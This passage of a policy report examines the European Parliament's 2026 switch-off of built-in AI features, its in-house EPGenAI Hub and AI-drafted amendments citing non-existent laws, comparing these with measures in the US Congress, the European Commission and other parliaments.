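Whether it does depends on how many summaries move and how much riskier the new place is. Suppose that pasting an email into a personal chatbot account is four times as risky as using the built-in summary. If a quarter of the summaries move there and the rest stop, the total risk stays the same:

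¼ × 4 = 1

Suppose that using a chatbot through a personal account is four times as risky as using the built-in AI features. The switch-off would then do more harm than good if more than a quarter of the use moved to such chatbots. The figure of four is invented, but the risk could well be higher in the chatbot because personal accounts can have looser terms.

About 2,100 people at the Parliament still used AI every day five months after the switch-off, according to July 2026 reports such as The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*. This is the only figure for the Parliament itself. Nobody has published a comparable figure from before February, so we don't know whether daily use changed.

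The count also combines uses that carry different risks. PCWPlus says only that these people use "some AI tool", which might mean a translator using a program the Parliament has approved or an assistant pasting a draft into a personal ChatGPT account. It is also unclear whether the figure includes private phones, where the Parliament would have trouble counting AI use.

In July, several committee chairs complained that MEPs and assistants were relying on AI to draft amendments, and The Next Web mentions a surge in amendments that needed translation. Barry Andrews, an Irish MEP, said he understood why colleagues relied on AI, "given our workload". That workload also gives MEPs a reason to look for another tool when one is switched off. But drafting amendments is a different task from summarising emails, and people could already use chatbots for it before February.

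Research on other workplaces supports part of the objection. For their 2025 report *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, including uploading sensitive company information to public tools. KPMG sells advice on AI, but the survey is large, and people are more likely to hide such behaviour than to invent it.

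Kilcoyne relies on his own institute's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index*, which he says found that enthusiastic public employees use AI without their employer's knowledge when their agencies do not provide it. This is closer to the Parliament's situation, but enthusiasts probably try harder than most of their colleagues to find tools.

Both surveys show that unapproved use is common. But the objection is about what people do after their employer switches off a tool, and neither survey compared the same people's behaviour before and after. Someone who used a summary button only because it was there may go back to reading. If the IT service kept the records, it could get better evidence by counting visits to the main chatbots from official devices in the weeks before and after 16 February, without reading anyone's prompts.

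### What the switch-off left open

A third criticism is that the measure did too little. An MEP can no longer tap "Summarise" on an email, but she can still paste it into ChatGPT on the same tablet or forward it to her private phone. The Next Web observed in February that many officials do not keep their official and private devices strictly separate.

By November, the Parliament still had not blocked public chatbots. Commercial applications such as ChatGPT and Claude will remain available for less sensitive tasks, according to *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (Kitson, 2026). That policy makes sense for a speech about a public report, but it relies on each user to recognise what is sensitive. Since April 2024, the Parliament's rules have forbidden staff to put sensitive information into public AI tools, but those rules do not cover MEPs.

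There is still good reason to treat built-in features more strictly than chatbots, because they may send text without the user realising it, while someone who pastes an email into a chatbot has at least chosen to send it. Switching them off prevents accidental disclosure, even if it does little against deliberate use.

The IT service could also make it harder for people to deliberately put work text into a chatbot on official devices. Apple's "managed pasteboard" control can stop users from pasting text from a work app into an app the organisation does not manage. It works with Apple's Mail, Calendar, Files and Notes, and is off by default. On supervised devices, administrators can also limit people to a list of approved apps. An administrator would need to test whether the pasteboard control also blocks pasting into a chatbot open in the browser. Neither control would stop an MEP from photographing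 the screen with her own phone.

These controls would interfere more with members' work than the switch-off did. An MEP has to paste text into many places, and she is an elected politician, not an employee of the IT service. If administrators decided which apps she could use, they would partly be deciding how she did her job. That may be why the email only asked members to be careful with outside apps, though no report gives the IT service's reasons. Blocking copying from a small set of confidential files would be easier to defend than blocking it from the whole mailbox, but someone would first have to mark those files.

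## What has the Parliament offered its members instead?

The Parliament's main alternative is EPGenAI Hub, its own platform, which will let MEPs and staff choose among several AI models. Some of the models run on the Parliament's servers, so a confidential email processed by those models would not reach an outside company. But the Parliament was still building the hub in early November 2026, more than eight months after the switch-off. By then its leaders were also worried about AI-written amendments citing laws that do not exist, a problem the hub does not solve.

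### Tools and rules before February 2026

The Parliament had been building AI tools for years. Pierluigi Casale, an innovation officer on leave from the institution, told the business technology site Verdict that he had worked on a service there that let staff upload their own documents and get a summary. It ran partly in the cloud and partly on the Parliament's machines. The interview apparently took place in April 2024, when Casale had been away for a year, so the work dates from about 2023. He recalled that one head of unit liked the tool because her staff would not otherwise have read a document overnight. He did not say whether MEPs could use it.

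The Parliament was slower to produce a plan for members. In June 2024 the journalist Nikolaj Nielsen asked it for documents on how AI would "empower" MEPs, including in drafting amendments. He also requested a roadmap mentioned in the minutes of the Bureau, which runs the Parliament's internal affairs. *AI generative software* (Nielsen, 2024) shows that the Parliament released a note on guidelines for responsible use and a governance paper of 5 March 2024 from the secretary-general, its most senior official. It said it held no such roadmap "at the moment".

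The staff rules date from April 2024. Staff must keep sensitive information out of public AI tools and put an "AI-assisted" label on anything they produce or change with AI, according to Collins. MEPs have no such labelling duty, so they can table an amendment written entirely by ChatGPT without disclosing it. It is unclear from the reports whether "staff" includes MEPs' personal assistants, who do much of the drafting.

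### The archive assistant

In October 2024 the Parliament chose Claude, Anthropic's model, to answer the public's questions about its historical archives. The tool, Ask the EP Archives, runs on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, obtained some of the Parliament's documents about the tool. ICCL's *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025) criticises nearly every stage of the project. The documents covered tests of only two models, Claude and Amazon's Titan, with thirty questions in French. The Parliament did not consider tools that work without a language model. It expected users to be researchers, archivists and historians, but opened the assistant to anyone. ICCL also found that the Parliament had not carried out a data protection impact assessment.

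One error in ICCL's account is hard to judge because ICCL names two different offices. It writes that Claude got the first president of the European Commission wrong, then gives the answer as "Robert Schuman 7" for the first president of the European Parliament. The Commission's first president was Walter Hallstein, so Schuman would be wrong. But if the question was about the Parliament, his name would be a defensible answer with a stray "7", since in 1958 he became the first president of the European Parliamentary Assembly, as the Parliament was then called. ICCL suspects that Claude had memorised the address of a Brussels café, but the number might also be a leftover footnote.

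One bad answer is not enough to estimate an error rate, and the tests used models that Anthropic has since replaced several times. ICCL's stronger point is that the Parliament opened the tool to the public after so little testing. People tend to trust what they read on a parliament's website, and a schoolchild is less likely than an archivist to notice a wrong name.

ICCL also asked about contracts, and the answer is the only reply from the Parliament that ICCL reports. The Parliament said it used Claude through the Commission, which acts as an intermediary for cloud services, and had "no direct contract" for either Bedrock or Claude. ICCL adds that neither institution had a contract with Anthropic for generative AI, and concludes that Amazon controls the system.

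That conclusion goes too far. Public bodies often buy through an intermediary, and a contract with Amazon can set binding terms for data on Amazon's servers. The archive's papers are also public, so a leak would do little harm. But the arrangement would deserve more scrutiny if MEPs used it for a draft amendment, because the Parliament would depend on terms another institution had negotiated.

### How EPGenAI Hub works

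MEPs have asked for something like the hub. In a resolution on the Parliament's 2024 spending, they called on its administration to provide a suite of AI tools for members and staff (European Parliament, 2026). They wanted the tools to use "on-premise infrastructure to prevent data leaks" and disclose nothing to third parties. They also wanted the Parliament to publish impact assessments for the AI systems it uses in its decisions and procedures, which would address one of ICCL's complaints.

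The hub only partly meets the request for on-premise tools. The Next Web reported in July that users choose a model based on how sensitive their task is. Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, run inside the Parliament's own systems. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet are more powerful but run on outside servers.

The Parliament can run Llama, GPT-OSS and Mistral Small itself because their developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. The memory formula from the discussion of tablets shows roughly what hardware this takes. The larger version of GPT-OSS has about 120 billion parameters, which at 4 bits each need:

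120 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 60 billion bytes, or about 60 GB

That is far too much for a tablet, but it fits on one data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. The Parliament would need more chips to serve hundreds of people at once, but it would hardly need its own data centre. No report gives the sizes of the models the Parliament runs.

*Evropski poslanci bodo začeli uporabljati umetno inteligenco* (2026), an article in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor, describes the outside models, by contrast, as available through external calls. This means that the hub sends the user's text to a server elsewhere and displays the reply. Because the Parliament's software sits between the MEP and the provider, it could remove the MEP's name, keep a record of what is sent or refuse to forward certain files, but whether it does any of this is unknown.

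By July the Parliament was demonstrating a test version to MEPs and staff, and it hoped to start rolling it out in September at the earliest.

### Which of the February concerns does the hub answer?

The IT service raised the first three concerns below in its email, and officials reportedly added the fourth. The hub's two kinds of model answer them to very different degrees:

| Concern in February | Models on the Parliament's servers | Models on outside servers |
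|---|---|---|
| Text leaves the device | It does, but stays within the Parliament | It leaves both the device and the Parliament |
| Unknown amount of data shared | No outside provider receives any | Easier to establish, because requests pass through the hub |
| Features keep changing | The Parliament decides when to replace a model | The provider can change its service |
| Provider might train on the text | It never receives the text | Depends on terms that nobody has reported |

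Running models on the Parliament's own servers almost fully addresses the concern behind the switch-off. The Parliament still has to protect those servers, and the 2024 breach of its recruitment application suggests that it cannot take their security for granted.

The budget resolution notes that political groups have substantial autonomy over their own IT services. MEPs want to hide much of their confidential information from rival groups, not from technology companies. A group may therefore also hesitate to put its negotiating position into a system that the central administration runs, especially if the system stores past conversations. The Parliament could ease this worry by deleting prompts quickly or keeping each group's data separate, but no report describes the hub's storage rules.

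The outside models improve on the built-in features mainly because the MEP decides what to submit. If developers later connect the hub to her mailbox, this advantage will shrink and the danger of prompt injection will grow. The text she submits still reaches a company that may keep it, so the outside models do not meet the demand that the tools disclose nothing to third parties.

The arrangement also relies on users to pick the right model. That is easy when an MEP wants help with a speech about a published report, but harder when she needs to compare forty pages of a rival group's confidential proposals with her own by the next morning. She should use a model on the Parliament's servers, but the task is difficult and the stronger models run on servers outside the Parliament. The hub would be safer if it defaulted to an internal model and asked for confirmation before sending anything out.

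The Next Web sees a contradiction between the hub's American models and the Parliament's wish for digital sovereignty, since the Parliament has also replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant. The contradiction is mostly symbolic for Llama and GPT-OSS on the Parliament's own machines, because Meta and OpenAI could not withdraw a model the Parliament has already downloaded. It is more serious for ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet. The Parliament's press service said the choice of models was under review and that European models were becoming available through cloud providers the Commission had recently contracted. Replacing ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet with those models would fit the preference for European tools that MEPs endorsed in November.

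### Does Llama run inside or outside the Parliament?

Two November articles contradict the July description. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Llama with ChatGPT and Claude as commercial tools that will stay available for less sensitive tasks, and Kitson gives the same list. If they are right, an MEP should not give Llama a confidential paper, although the July reports include it among the models meant for such papers.

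The July version is more likely to be correct. It separates the models in detail, and the three it places inside the Parliament are all models an organisation can download and run. The agreement between the November articles adds little evidence, because both relay the same Politico report. Meta develops Llama, so a reporter condensing the story could easily have listed it with the products of other large companies. The Parliament may also have moved Llama during its review of the models, or it may offer Llama in both places.

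The November articles also leave unclear whether the hub still includes outside models. Both describe it as running on the Parliament's own systems and mention the commercial tools separately. The Parliament may have removed the outside models from the hub since July, leaving members to use ChatGPT and Claude as public apps, or the reporters may have used "hub" only for the internal models. This matters for confidentiality because the Parliament could negotiate stricter terms for access through the hub than a personal ChatGPT account offers.

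### Amendments that cite laws that do not exist

While the hub was in testing, complaints about AI shifted from what members put into the tools to what the tools produced. The committee chairs who warned about the problem in July had noticed recognisable drafting styles and occasional references to laws that do not exist. heise online's *AI floods EU institutions with requests and hallucinations* (2026) described a flood of amendments and questions by mid-November and reported that officials and lawmakers were warning of risks to democracy.

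Language models often invent laws. They write by predicting likely text, and references to EU laws follow a regular pattern of act type, year, number and subject, so a model can produce a convincing reference to a regulation that doesn't exist. Nobody has published a count of amendments that cite invented laws, though The Next Web's use of "odd" suggests that they were uncommon in July. Even a few can waste translators' and lawyers' time, since they may work on an amendment before anyone notices that its legal basis doesn't exist.

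The hub will not prevent this by itself. A model hosted on the Parliament's servers can invent a regulation as easily as one hosted in California, and the weaker internal models may do so more often. The EU publishes its laws, with their official numbers, in a free database, so a simple program could look up every law an amendment cites and flag those it cannot find. This would help less when an amendment cites a real law but misstates its content, which takes a lawyer to notice.

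Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, said the institution had "not been immune to AI slop" and misleading AI-generated content. He wants MEPs to "lead by example" as the Act's transparency rules take effect, though those rules probably would not require an MEP to label an amendment. For text, they require disclosure only when AI-generated material is published to inform the public, and they exempt text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for. An MEP who signs an amendment could reasonably claim that exemption, even after a hasty review.

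Barry Andrews, the Irish MEP who sympathised with his colleagues' workload, has a different objection. He regards questions, speeches and amendments as "core democratic functions which voters elected us to perform". On this view, an AI-written speech would be a problem even if it were accurate.

Andrews has tried to turn this into rules for his own party. The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026) describes a draft policy he circulated to Fianna Fáil's MEPs in June. Under the draft, they would not use AI to write speeches, opinion pieces, parliamentary questions or letters to constituents, or to decide how to vote. They could use it to summarise public documents, suggest policy options and find counterarguments.

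The draft also lets AI "assist" with questions, amendments and correspondence, but its weak point is that it gives little guidance on what counts as assistance. A chatbot that shortens a question an MEP has written is clearly assisting. It is less clear whether the policy allows a chatbot to suggest five questions if she then picks one and changes a few words. Andrews wrote the paper with AI's help, which is consistent with a policy that allows AI to generate ideas. He would limit AI summaries to public documents, which would also have kept members from using the built-in features for confidential email, even if those features were switched on.

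### The event of 4 November and the planned guidelines

On 4 November the Parliament held an event on AI in legislative work. Its president, Roberta Metsola, told members that drafting an amendment with AI could not replace a constructive exchange with a colleague, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA*. She said legal research, too, still requires judgement in hard cases. She also wanted citizens to know when lawmakers had used AI, so that they could hold the right people responsible.

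The secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, gave the most concrete example. An MEP had asked an AI tool (ChatGPT, according to Le Monde Informatique) for legal advice and received a wrong answer, which the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove. Reports do not identify the MEP or the legal question, so it is unclear whether the mistake was obvious or one that a human adviser might also have made. But the case shows how an answer the MEP could get in under a minute left other people with the work of showing in detail why it was wrong.

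Chiocchetti said AI could help staff sort through thousands of amendments, but MEPs should remain responsible for drafting and reviewing laws. Sorting suits current tools better than either of those tasks because staff can check a sample of the results, and putting an amendment in the wrong group does less harm than inventing a law.

He said the administration would soon present new guidelines to the Parliament's leadership, based on three principles:

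- Be open about the use of AI.
- Never put sensitive documents into a public AI tool.
- Check AI output before it goes out.

The first two largely repeat the 2024 staff rules, which the Parliament is also revising. They would be new for MEPs, and the rule on sensitive documents would also apply on private phones, which the switch-off does not cover. The hub would make that rule easier to follow because members could use it for confidential emails. Until it is ready, members who follow the rule will have to do without AI for sensitive documents or find another tool that the Parliament has approved.

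The guidelines may not bind MEPs, however. The secretary-general heads the administration and can instruct its staff, but MEPs are elected and exercise their mandate independently. To impose a duty on them, the Parliament may have to change its rules of procedure, which govern how members table amendments and ask questions. When the committee chairs asked for guidelines in July, they heard that the constitutional affairs committee might have to do the work.

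Such a change needs the votes of at least 361 of the 720 MEPs, a majority of all members and not just of those present. The resolution of 12 November on AI in the institutions received 405, so a majority for some kind of rule is conceivable. But MEPs might be less willing to back a disclosure duty, which would apply to their own offices every week, than a non-binding text supporting human oversight.

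Enforcement would be difficult too. Programs for detecting AI-written text miss some of it and wrongly flag some human writing, which might include the stiff, regular prose of an MEP writing in her third language. A rule requiring members to verify every law they cite would be much easier to enforce, because anyone can look up whether the law exists.

### Is the switch-off still in force?

The switch-off is probably still in force, though the evidence is thin. No published report up to early December 2026 describes the IT service turning a built-in AI feature back on or finishing the assessment it began in February. Stanciuc and Kitson both mention the switch-off in their November articles as an example of the Parliament's caution, and neither mentions a reversal. But their articles are mainly about the guidelines, so they may not have asked.

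A complete reversal would have been hard to hide. Hundreds of MEPs and their assistants would have seen the buttons return, and the February email reached Politico on the day the IT service sent it or soon after. A smaller change, such as restoring a proofreading tool, could more easily have gone unnoticed by outsiders because the Parliament never published the list of disabled features. The Parliament could say whether its assessment is complete without naming any products, so security does not fully explain its silence on that point.

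There is no sign that the hub has opened to everyone either. No launch was reported in September, and in November Stanciuc and Kitson still described it as under development. Testers have presumably used it since the summer, but the Parliament has not said how many there are or given a new date for everyone else.

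## How have other parliaments and public bodies handled the same problem?

The US Congress and the European Commission let their staff use AI but limit them to approved products. The closest precedent for the switch-off is the US House of Representatives' removal of Microsoft Copilot from its Windows computers in 2024, over fears that it would leak data to cloud services the House had not approved. The House brought Copilot back about a year and a half later, on different terms.

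### What EU parliaments reported in February 2026

COSAC is the conference of the European affairs committees of the EU's parliaments. Its secretariat surveyed the parliaments about AI for the March 2026 meeting. Replies were due on 9 February, a week before the switch-off. The secretariat received 36 responses, including one from the European Parliament (COSAC, 2026).

Seventeen respondents used commercial or other outside tools, and 12 had built their own. Finland's parliament and the European Parliament did both, so the number using AI was:

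17 + 12 − 2 = 27, or three quarters of the 36

Four more were considering it. The other five, in Bulgaria, Croatia, Slovakia and both chambers in Romania, had no plans to use AI.

The survey does not show how many parliaments restrict AI, because the secretariat didn't ask about bans. It asked about the main risks and obstacles instead, and 33 respondents answered:

| Risk or obstacle | Respondents naming it | Did the European Parliament name it? |
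|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or reliability | 26 | Yes |
| Data protection, legal or ethical concerns | 22 | Yes |
| Budget | 16 | Yes |
| No tools tailored to parliaments | 11 | Yes |
| Lack of technical expertise | 7 | No |
| No formal AI policy, or difficulty adopting one | 7 | Yes |
| Resistance to change | 6 | No |

Security was not one of the listed options. The German Bundestag and the Italian Senate raised it in their own words, so others might have ticked it if it had been listed. Some answers also seem to describe expectations more than experience. Latvia's parliament, for example, had not adopted any AI tools but listed cost efficiency among the benefits it had observed.

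A few parliaments volunteered details of their rules. Poland's lower house, the Sejm, came closest to addressing built-in features. In November 2025 its administration adopted binding rules for employees that cover AI in office software as well as separate tools, with examples of allowed and prohibited uses. Such rules clearly cover a summary button inside a mail app, while it is uncertain whether the European Parliament's switch-off does. But employees can follow such rules only if they know they are using AI, and some built-in features run automatically.

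Spain's parliament wanted to teach staff not to upload unpublished documents to platforms that might use them to train models. Its guidelines were awaiting final approval in February. Denmark's parliament had given its administrative staff Microsoft Copilot for daily work, but said the tools were too new for it to know the benefits.

### What the European Parliament told COSAC

The European Parliament's full reply, which COSAC published in an annex, mentions a committee vote on 28 January 2026, so the Parliament must have finished it less than three weeks before the switch-off. The Parliament reported using AI for translation, research, and drafting or summarising documents, and said that the tools saved time and made work easier. It left the space for further comments blank.

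A week after the deadline, the European Parliament's IT service switched off summarising tools. The two positions are compatible, because COSAC asked about tools that a parliament had "developed or adopted", and a feature that arrives in a tablet update is arguably neither. Built-in features may be difficult to manage partly because, if nobody at an institution chose a tool, nobody may have assessed it before people started using it.

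The Parliament also reported that it had trained its staff in AI, but not its members. Seven respondents, including the Estonian and Finnish parliaments, had trained both. This matters because the advice on private phones left the settings to MEPs.

### The US House removed Copilot, then bought it

In June 2023 the US House of Representatives banned the free version of ChatGPT and allowed limited use of the paid one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). On 29 March 2024 its chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, told staff that the House would remove Copilot from all its Windows devices and block it, as Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024) reported. She said the House's cybersecurity office saw a threat of leaks to "non-House approved cloud services", according to Reuters' *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot,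 Axios reports* (2024).

Microsoft was then supplying Copilot with Windows 11, so the House was disabling part of an operating system it kept using, as the European Parliament did two years later. Szpindor's objection would still have allowed the House to approve a version of Copilot that ran on a cloud service it trusted. The European Parliament's IT service wants to know what data the features share, but has not said what sharing it would accept.

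In September 2025 the House reversed course. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that the House would offer staff up to 6,000 licences for a year, with added data protections. The licences could cover roughly a third of the 15,000 to 19,000 people who use the House network each day. According to FedScoop, the House had reached an agreement with Microsoft for its Microsoft 365 package and would run the deployment as a pilot.

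The US House's reversal took almost 18 months. One case is a poor basis for a forecast, but if the European Parliament took as long, its built-in features would return in August 2027. Factors other than security also played a part in the House's decision. House Speaker Mike Johnson presented the rollout as evidence that the United States was serious about winning the AI race, and his office was discussing an offer under which AI companies sold their services to the government for one dollar.

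In June 2026, after a pilot, all House staff received a "secure AI chatbot", according to the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which does not name the product. In July, the Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026) invited staff to build their own AI tools in a sandbox, an isolated system for experiments.

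Approving tools has not made the rules clear to everyone. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff, testified in March that they felt behind and "unsure of what is permitted", and that the House's security reviews took too long for a technology that changes so quickly. The European Parliament's IT service described the same problem, but the House reviews products before it allows them, so staff mostly just lose time when a review is slow. A feature that arrives switched on can expose data before the review is finished.

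The House was also still preparing to test Microsoft's sensitivity labels, which mark confidential files, when it released the chatbot. The lack of testing matters less if the chatbot sees only what users give it than if it can search their mailboxes.

By August, congressional staff were using AI to write speeches, draft amendments and sort constituents' mail, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). None of the parliaments in COSAC's survey reported using AI to manage letters from citizens, though an official survey could easily miss what individual members' offices do.

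The Post found that Congress had adopted AI "quickly, broadly and with little oversight". The paper listed Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and, in the House, Claude as cleared for official work. Representative Anna Paulina Luna told the paper that many staff also used Grok, which she liked best. If Grok was not approved, offering four official chatbots had not stopped people from using others.

### The US Senate keeps AI out of the mailbox

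In March 2026 the US Senate approved Copilot Chat, ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini Chat for use with its data, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. The chief information officer of the Sergeant at Arms, the office that oversees the chamber's computers and security, gave the approval. Every employee could use Copilot Chat and would also get a free licence for one of the other two.

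The full memo, published in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*, tells staff that Copilot Chat has access only to what they put in a prompt and does not search email, Teams chats or shared folders on its own. It also says Copilot Chat runs in Microsoft's cloud for government customers. The memo gives no such details for ChatGPT or Gemini.

McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the Senate still had not authorised more advanced tools in September. Chen (2026), in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*, writes that Senate policy prohibits tools that can access email or internal drives by themselves, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Chen's wording closely follows a passage in the memo that describes how Copilot Chat works and does not set a rule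 for other products. Chen's explanation is plausible, but McDaniel's report is better evidence that advanced tools remain off limits.

The Senate therefore permits cloud processing but limits what a tool can read without being asked. This gives good protection against attacks such as ReLeak, in which Copilot found an attacker's email while searching the victim's mailbox. For the attack to work in the Senate, an aide would have to paste the malicious email into the chatbot herself. The limit doesn't affect what data the provider keeps, so the Senate has to rely on its contracts to control that.

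It also depends on the software working as described. Microsoft was fixing a fault in how Copilot Chat handled confidential emails only weeks before the memo, though the Senate might have had a more restricted version.

### The European Commission built its own service

The European Commission adopted staff guidelines on public AI tools in April 2023, a year before the European Parliament adopted its own, and a broader AI strategy in January 2024, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It instructed staff in the guidelines not to enter personal data or unpublished information into public chatbots.

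The Commission then built GPT@EC, a generative AI service open to all its staff. Other Commission software can also use it, so a department can add a summary function to its own document system without finding a separate provider. The Commission planned to release a first version of the code as open source in 2026. Another institution could then adapt the service, though it would still need its own servers or a cloud contract.

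Commission staff have an official alternative to public chatbots, GPT@EC, while in November MEPs were still waiting for theirs, the EPGenAI Hub. But GPT@EC only handles text that staff or connected systems send to it. It does not stop a phone's built-in summary feature from sending an email elsewhere, so the Commission still has to decide what to do about such features.

### How the switch-off differs from the TikTok ban

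The European Parliament announced its TikTok ban on 28 February 2023, five days after the Commission, and blocked the app on official devices from 20 March. As in 2026, it could only give advice about private phones, and it recommended deleting the app from them. The UK Parliament, also in March, decided to block TikTok on its devices and its wider network.

The Next Web describes the data concerns behind the European Parliament's two measures as similar. In both cases, Parliament worried about a company collecting information from official devices. Many apps collect a lot of data, but TikTok stood out because its owner, ByteDance, is Chinese. Governments feared that China could force the company to hand over data or influence what users saw. A technical change to the app would not have removed that fear while ByteDance still owned it.

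The 2026 measure disabled functions inside products that the Parliament still uses, which makes it harder to enforce than the removal of an app such as TikTok, but easier to reverse. An administrator can easily check that TikTok is gone, whereas any update may bring new AI features. The IT service can keep a feature off without distrusting its maker, and could restore it if the maker showed that the text stayed on the device.

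The TikTok ban is weak evidence for Kilcoyne's fear that the switch-off will become permanent, but it does show that a precaution can last for years if nobody has a strong reason to end it. MEPs have more reason to want a summary tool back than to want TikTok on a work phone, but they may press less for its return once they have the hub.

### What parliamentary officials concluded in Rome

Senior officials from 23 parliaments in Africa, the Americas, Europe and the Middle East met in Rome on 13–15 May 2026. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a worldwide organisation of national parliaments, held the meeting with the Italian and Brazilian chambers of deputies. The summary in the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) cites preliminary data showing that 88 percent of parliaments use AI. Officials said that much of this use was informal and undeclared.

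They paid particular attention to "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that members and staff use without official approval. They saw it partly as a sign that the official tools did not meet people's needs, and concluded that bans alone rarely work. In its July newsletter, the IPU advised parliaments to compete with shadow AI by offering trusted alternatives. One institution had built approved connections for unofficial tools, so that their requests at least passed through systems it had tested. Some members had also bought AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside any contract with the institution.

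This advice supports the main criticism of the switch-off, that the European Parliament removed tools before it had a replacement. It is less clear that the advice counts against the switch-off itself, because the officials were discussing tools that people go out of their way to use, while the Parliament disabled features that some MEPs may never have noticed. The meeting produced no figures on whether better official tools reduce shadow AI. The participants came from a network of relatively advanced parliaments, and many presumably run AI projects themselves, so they had practical experience but also a reason to favour supplying more AI.

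The officials identified emails, working documents and files in transit as the hardest data to control. They also worried that an assistant with access to unpublished committee papers could break parliamentary rules by including material from them in other documents. One proposed remedy was to label sensitive documents and tell AI tools to skip them. According to the summary, this requires consistent labelling. A fault in Copilot in early 2026 showed that the software may also ignore a correct label.

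They considered complete independence from foreign technology neither realistic nor desirable for most parliaments. They preferred to use commercial models where suitable and apply stricter rules to sensitive data, which is broadly how the European Parliament designed its hub. They also recommended planning for the loss of a provider. Two weeks before the meeting, a provider had switched off a model that one parliament was using, and the parliament had to find and test a replacement at short notice. This happened before the US government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June, and the IPU treats it mainly as a problem of supplier reliability.

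The officials expected agents, which carry out several steps on their own, to be harder to govern than chatbots. They named prompt injection and data leaks among the risks, and wanted parliaments to decide, before deploying an agent, who would supervise it and at which steps. The Senate has not yet authorised such tools.

### Has anyone followed the European Parliament?

None of these institutions is on record as having followed the European Parliament's example. The House removed Copilot almost two years before the switch-off, and the Sejm adopted its rules three months before it. The Senate's memo came a few weeks after the switch-off, but it does not mention the Parliament, and it gave staff more AI tools. The Senate also limits advanced tools, but neither McDaniel nor Chen is known to have attributed those limits to the Parliament's decision.

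The day after the switch-off, The Next Web wrote that it was not yet clear whether other governments would do the same. An institution could have done so quietly, since it would have little incentive to announce that it had disabled a feature for security reasons.
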